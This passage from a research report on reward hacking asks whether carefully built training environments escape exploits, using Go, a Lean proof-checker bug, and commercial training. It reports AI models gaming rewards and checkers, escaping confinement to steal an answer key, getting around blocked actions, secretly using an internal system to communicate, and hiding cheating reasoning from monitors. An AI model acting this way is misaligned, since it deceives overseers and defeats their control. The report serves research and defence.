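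This gives some support to the strong conclusion, since the type of flaw predicted exploiting better than the identity of the model. But the large share for combinations means that a model's behaviour with one flaw was a poor guide to its behaviour with another, which counts against any simple ranking. The kinds of flaw also appeared in different games, so the 39% includes differences between the games. All 12 models were fairly capable, so adding one too weak to use the file system would probably raise the models' share of the variation. Adding a version with no flaws would probably raise the environments' share, since every environment tested had one.

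## Whether well-built environments escape the problem

Every environment in that comparison contained a planted flaw, and many of the exploits in earlier sections used flaws that look avoidable. A competent engineer could have prevented the overflow in Feldt's brake simulator and made GenProg's test scripts check the output. Critics can therefore reasonably argue that the famous cases reflect crude simulators and weak tests, and that careful designers would not have the problem.

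Some of the evidence supports the critics. Hardening one benchmark removed most of its exploits, and audits of recent coding tasks found far fewer exploits in some collections than in others. The existence theorems don't refute the critics, since an exploit can exist without any search reaching it. Environments with almost exact rules are a fairer test, because they give a careful designer the best chance of success.

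### Go

Researchers have found two gaps even in the board game Go, where the scoring program applies the rules that define winning. The program does not have to approximate physics, and a high score almost has to mean that the player won.

The first concerns dead stones. At the end of a game, human players agree which stones could not have survived and remove them. Go programs commonly use rules that omit this step and count every stone on the board as alive. Before the attack on KataGo described in the first section, the same group trained another opponent that exploited this difference. It induced KataGo to end games early and won because the scoring counted stray stones that human players would have removed.

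The second gap is the opponent. The group's later attack beat KataGo without relying on that scoring rule, yet human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. The attack is an intended solution if the aim is to defeat KataGo. But a fixed copy of KataGo is a flawed environment for learning to play Go well, because exploiting a blind spot in the opponent earns more reward than playing skillfully. Exact rules removed most of the difference between score and goal, but using a learned opponent reintroduced some of it.

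### A bug in a proof checker

Proof checkers apply exact rules to a much wider range of tasks. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the *kernel*, verifies every step of a proof, so a model should get no reward for a plausible argument with a gap.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) introduced two models that write Lean proofs, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition. The table shows how many problems each model solved, according to the first version of the paper.

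| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 23 | 11 |
| 671 billion parameters | 16 | 49 |

The small model did surprisingly well without written reasoning, and solved 13 problems that the large one had not. Ren and colleagues called this "skill discovery". They noticed that the small model often used Lean's functions for *cardinals* (the sizes of finite and infinite sets), which the large model did not use.

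Within a day of the release, Lean users saw that the two example proofs in the paper proved nothing (Zulip Chat Archive, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, 2025). Both proofs contained *apply?*, a command people use while writing a proof to search Lean's library for a result that fits the current goal. If the search fails, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder and normally warns that the proof is incomplete.

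The proofs also used the cardinal functions in a way that left a type's *universe level*, a technical property, undetermined. Lean normally reports this as an error. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the combination suppressed both messages in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used. Lean stopped before adding the theorem to its records and reported no problem. It never passed a false proof to the kernel, so the kernel never accepted one. But a researcher who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover said that its checker relied on Lean's messages, and that the new one should work the same way. Such a checker would accept these proofs because Lean reported no problem.

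Either half of this exploit alone makes Lean print a message and so gets no reward, which means that no partial reward guided training toward the full exploit. Reinforcement learning could still have found the combination by chance. Each step of DeepSeek's training sampled 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in all. A combination that initially appeared in one of every 10,000 attempts would turn up in more than half of such steps.

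DeepSeek later revised the paper. According to the Zulip Chat Archive, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and adds that the large model's outputs show no such behaviour. In August 2025, a Lean user questioned the claim about the large model. DeepSeek had originally published a proof with the same trick for a problem in miniF2F, another benchmark. After DeepSeek withdrew the proof, the large model's reported score in that problem's category fell from 18 out of 18 to 17.

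The first version of the paper suggests a different source for that proof. It credits 220 of the 244 solutions in this part of miniF2F (90.2%) to a process in which a 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the steps. The large model then solved two more problems, both in a different category from the suspect proof, so that proof probably came from a small model as well. If so, the trick may have entered through the worked proofs that DeepSeek collected for training, much as the cheating examples did in *Countdown-Code*.

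*LeanTree* (2025), which presents a tool for proof search, also suggests that only the small model had learned the trick. The case supports the weak conclusion that an optimizer doesn't have to be strong to find exploits, even when the judge is nearly exact. It is poor evidence that small models exploit more than large ones, because the published comparison involves one model of each size and the large one could earn more reward without the trick.

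Some more careful builders would have missed this bug too. Critics can call this environment badly built, since Lean 4.9.0 was about ten months old and one user's tests found the silent failure only in versions up to 4.12. But lean4checker, a standard tool that rechecks proofs independently, reported no error when a user tried it. SafeVerify, a stricter tool, caught the bug because it compares each submission with the theorem it is supposed to contain, and the theorem was missing.

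#### Errors in the statements

Even with a fixed checker, a problem can be exploitable, because the kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and whoever translated the problem into Lean may have made a mistake. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench's leaderboard, ran SafeVerify on the large model's 49 solutions, and all of them passed. Tsoukalas also compared the formal statements with the original problems and found that two were much easier than intended, which left 47 solutions. The proofs of those two statements are exploits by the definition used here, although few people would call them cheating.

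Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such errors in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems, counting copies of the same problem separately. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings and proved 398 to be real defects. Half of the 398 were unsound axioms in ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek had released with its provers. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a model can "prove" whatever an axiom asserts.

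Other errors are harder to see. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerns an endless repeating word whose shortest period is *N*. The translation required that no number smaller than *N* be a period but did not exclude zero, which is trivially a period of every word. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them. DeepSeek's revised paper includes an example of its model exploiting this. A proving system called Aristotle proved a translation of one of Paul Erdős's problems that was weaker than the original. Nobody had noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

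Many defects make a problem impossible rather than easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 provably defective statements, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. An impossible statement offers nothing to exploit by itself, but Prime Intellect expects other exploits to spread on tasks of this kind.

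Proof checking thus comes close to the critics' ideal only in the kernel, which appears to have worked throughout. The flaws were in the surrounding software and the translations, and most of a working environment consists of parts like these.

### Environments in commercial training

Few tasks have anything as reliable as a kernel. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic deliberately produced a badly behaved model by training one the size of the company's Opus line on 80 of its own production environments. The model learned to exploit them, and the behaviour spread to other settings. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its confinement and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. The version they started from never carried out unauthorised attacks.

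The researchers selected the 80 environments because they already knew that models could exploit them, so these are not a random sample. Their summary doesn't give the total number of Anthropic's production environments, so readers can't calculate what share the 80 represent. Even with a known total, that share would be only a minimum for exploitable environments, because others may have flaws that nobody has noticed.

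Still, the number shows that exploitable environments also occur outside student projects and small research groups. The researchers describe their experiment as a plausible picture of training without the company's considerable work to prevent and detect exploits. That partly supports the critics, since it implies that this work helps. But one of the researchers writes that exploiting is very hard to eliminate from large amounts of reinforcement learning, and will probably become harder to eliminate as models improve.

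Anthropic gives a similarly mixed account in its assessment of security incidents involving its models. It reports that what it calls biased reasoning has become less common across its production models, and it suspects that updated training environments are responsible. But it also warns that reward hacking in reinforcement learning is getting harder to reduce. The improvement is in how the models reason, so it does not measure how much exploiting fell.

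#### What followed the laboratories' repairs

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds general agreement that making environments harder to exploit reduces exploiting. It adds that more capable models find more ways to cheat on hard tasks, and that preventing every form of cheating is usually infeasible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, produced the review in September 2026.

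Models sometimes look for another route after developers block one. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, its coding agents tried to get around the block with other commands. At OpenAI, models in training exploited an internal software-management system for over two months, until a crash in early July 2026 revealed it. OpenAI withdrew the models' access and patched the weaknesses, but within days they had found another way to use the same system to communicate.

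Changing the reward has also had unwanted effects. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model when a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning could teach it to hide that reasoning and keep cheating. The Qwen team later reported that penalising particular patterns of activity reduced exploiting but did not eliminate it.

These cases resemble the repair sequences in StarCraft and hide-and-seek, and the record probably overrepresents failed repairs here too. A repair may prevent most exploiting even if persistent search can still find a few workarounds.

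Rogero finds no consistent answer to whether more capable models exploit more often. The coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a test whose tasks a model can pass only by cheating, found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models. *SpecBench* found the opposite. Rogero is more confident that exploits have become more sophisticated, so repairs aimed at simple exploits may not stop complicated ones.

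Some flaws are also outside the builder's control. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful ones as retrieving a known fix instead of working one out. In March 2026, Anthropic described 18 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test it was taking and tried to recover the answers, succeeding in two. Unlike a Go board, an environment with internet access includes whatever other people have published, so its builder cannot check all of it.

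### When the obvious flaws are gone

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from a simulated company network that it had hardened, with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, but two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had provided extra starting access.

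This fits the idea that an optimizer's strength matters more as flaws become rarer. The formula for blind search shows why. Suppose a weak search makes 100 independent tries and a strong one makes 10,000.

| Exploit density | Weak search finds an exploit | Strong search finds an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

At a density of 1%, both searches usually find an exploit, so the result is mostly due to the flawed environment. At 0.01%, the weak search usually finds nothing, but the strong search still finds an exploit more often than not. At 0.0001%, the environment is fairly safe from both, although the strong search is about a hundred times as likely to succeed. Hardening reduces the danger in every case, but it protects against weak searches first. A designer who removes flaws until a current model stops finding exploits may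 have reached only the 0.01% row.

Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, reports results that fit this pattern in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On small challenges that simulate network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The two models differed far more on AISI's network, where a way in was presumably harder to find. But Irregular reports that even GPT-6 Astra, the stronger optimizer, did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

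A hacking test is an imperfect analogy for training. The models were asked to break in, so the results measure their ability to find weaknesses and are weak evidence of whether they would exploit flaws unasked. They also needed to succeed only once, whereas a training run must produce an exploit often enough to reinforce it. But training involves a great many attempts and reinforces whatever scores well, so it can pick up an exploit that no model was looking for, as may have happened with DeepSeek's prover. The models in the hacking test also differ in ways other than strength.

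AISI specialises in tests of this kind and had set out to harden the network, but because of a setup error, the models started with access that AISI had not meant to give them.

### A standard for "badly built"

AISI and Irregular both describe targets as hardened, but they may not mean the same thing by it. "Badly built" is even vaguer, because critics can apply it to any environment once someone finds an exploit there. If "well-built" just means having no exploits, then the claim that well-built environments escape the problem is true by definition, and we can't use it to predict which environments will have exploits.

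DeepSeek's checker shows how easily the judgment of whether an environment is well built can depend on hindsight. Relying on the absence of a warning now looks careless, and some Lean users said so at once, but they disagreed about the proper check. Several recommended a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, which would have exposed the problem in Lean 4.9.0. But in version 4.19, a different bug in that command could make an incomplete theorem appear sound. One user concluded that no method yet had general agreement.

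The claim becomes testable if people set the standard before anyone finds an exploit. One option is a checklist. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that Lean benchmarks ban axioms from problem files, state the version of Lean they need and require authors to declare every variable. They also recommend automatic checks for traps in Lean's arithmetic, such as 2 − 3 equaling 0 for natural numbers. These rules take little effort to apply, and two people applying them should reach the same verdict. But a checklist covers only known kinds of flaw, and one written in early 2025 would probably not have mentioned the combination that DeepSeek's model used.

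An audit depends less on foreseeing particular flaws. A chosen model could make a fixed number of attempts to find an exploit in each task, and the environment would count as well built if the model succeeded on fewer than, say, 5% of tasks. Rajan's audits found exploits on 3% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, which would have passed, and on 8% in DeepSWE, which would have failed. The standard has to specify the model, because a newer model found more than twice as many exploits as an older one on the same tasks. An unchanged environment may therefore pass this year and fail next year.

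A third possibility is to measure the effort needed to find a first exploit, in attempts, hours or money. This would distinguish an environment that fails on the tenth attempt from one that fails on the millionth. It would also show how much testing a strong assurance requires. If *n* independent attempts produce no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred steps of training at DeepSeek's scale involve 819,200 attempts. To be confident that such a run would contain fewer than one exploit on average, auditors would need to make about 2.5 million attempts without finding any, about three times as many as in the run.

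Testers could use fewer attempts if their attacker were better at finding exploits than the model in training, since exploits would make up a larger share of its attempts. The result would still apply only to that attacker, and a deliberate search might miss a flaw that a model triggers by accident.

Repeating this measurement after every repair would test the critics' view directly, because careful construction should make each new exploit take more effort to find than the last. Rogero describes new workarounds appearing after several repairs, but doesn't report how much effort it took to find an exploit before and after any of them.
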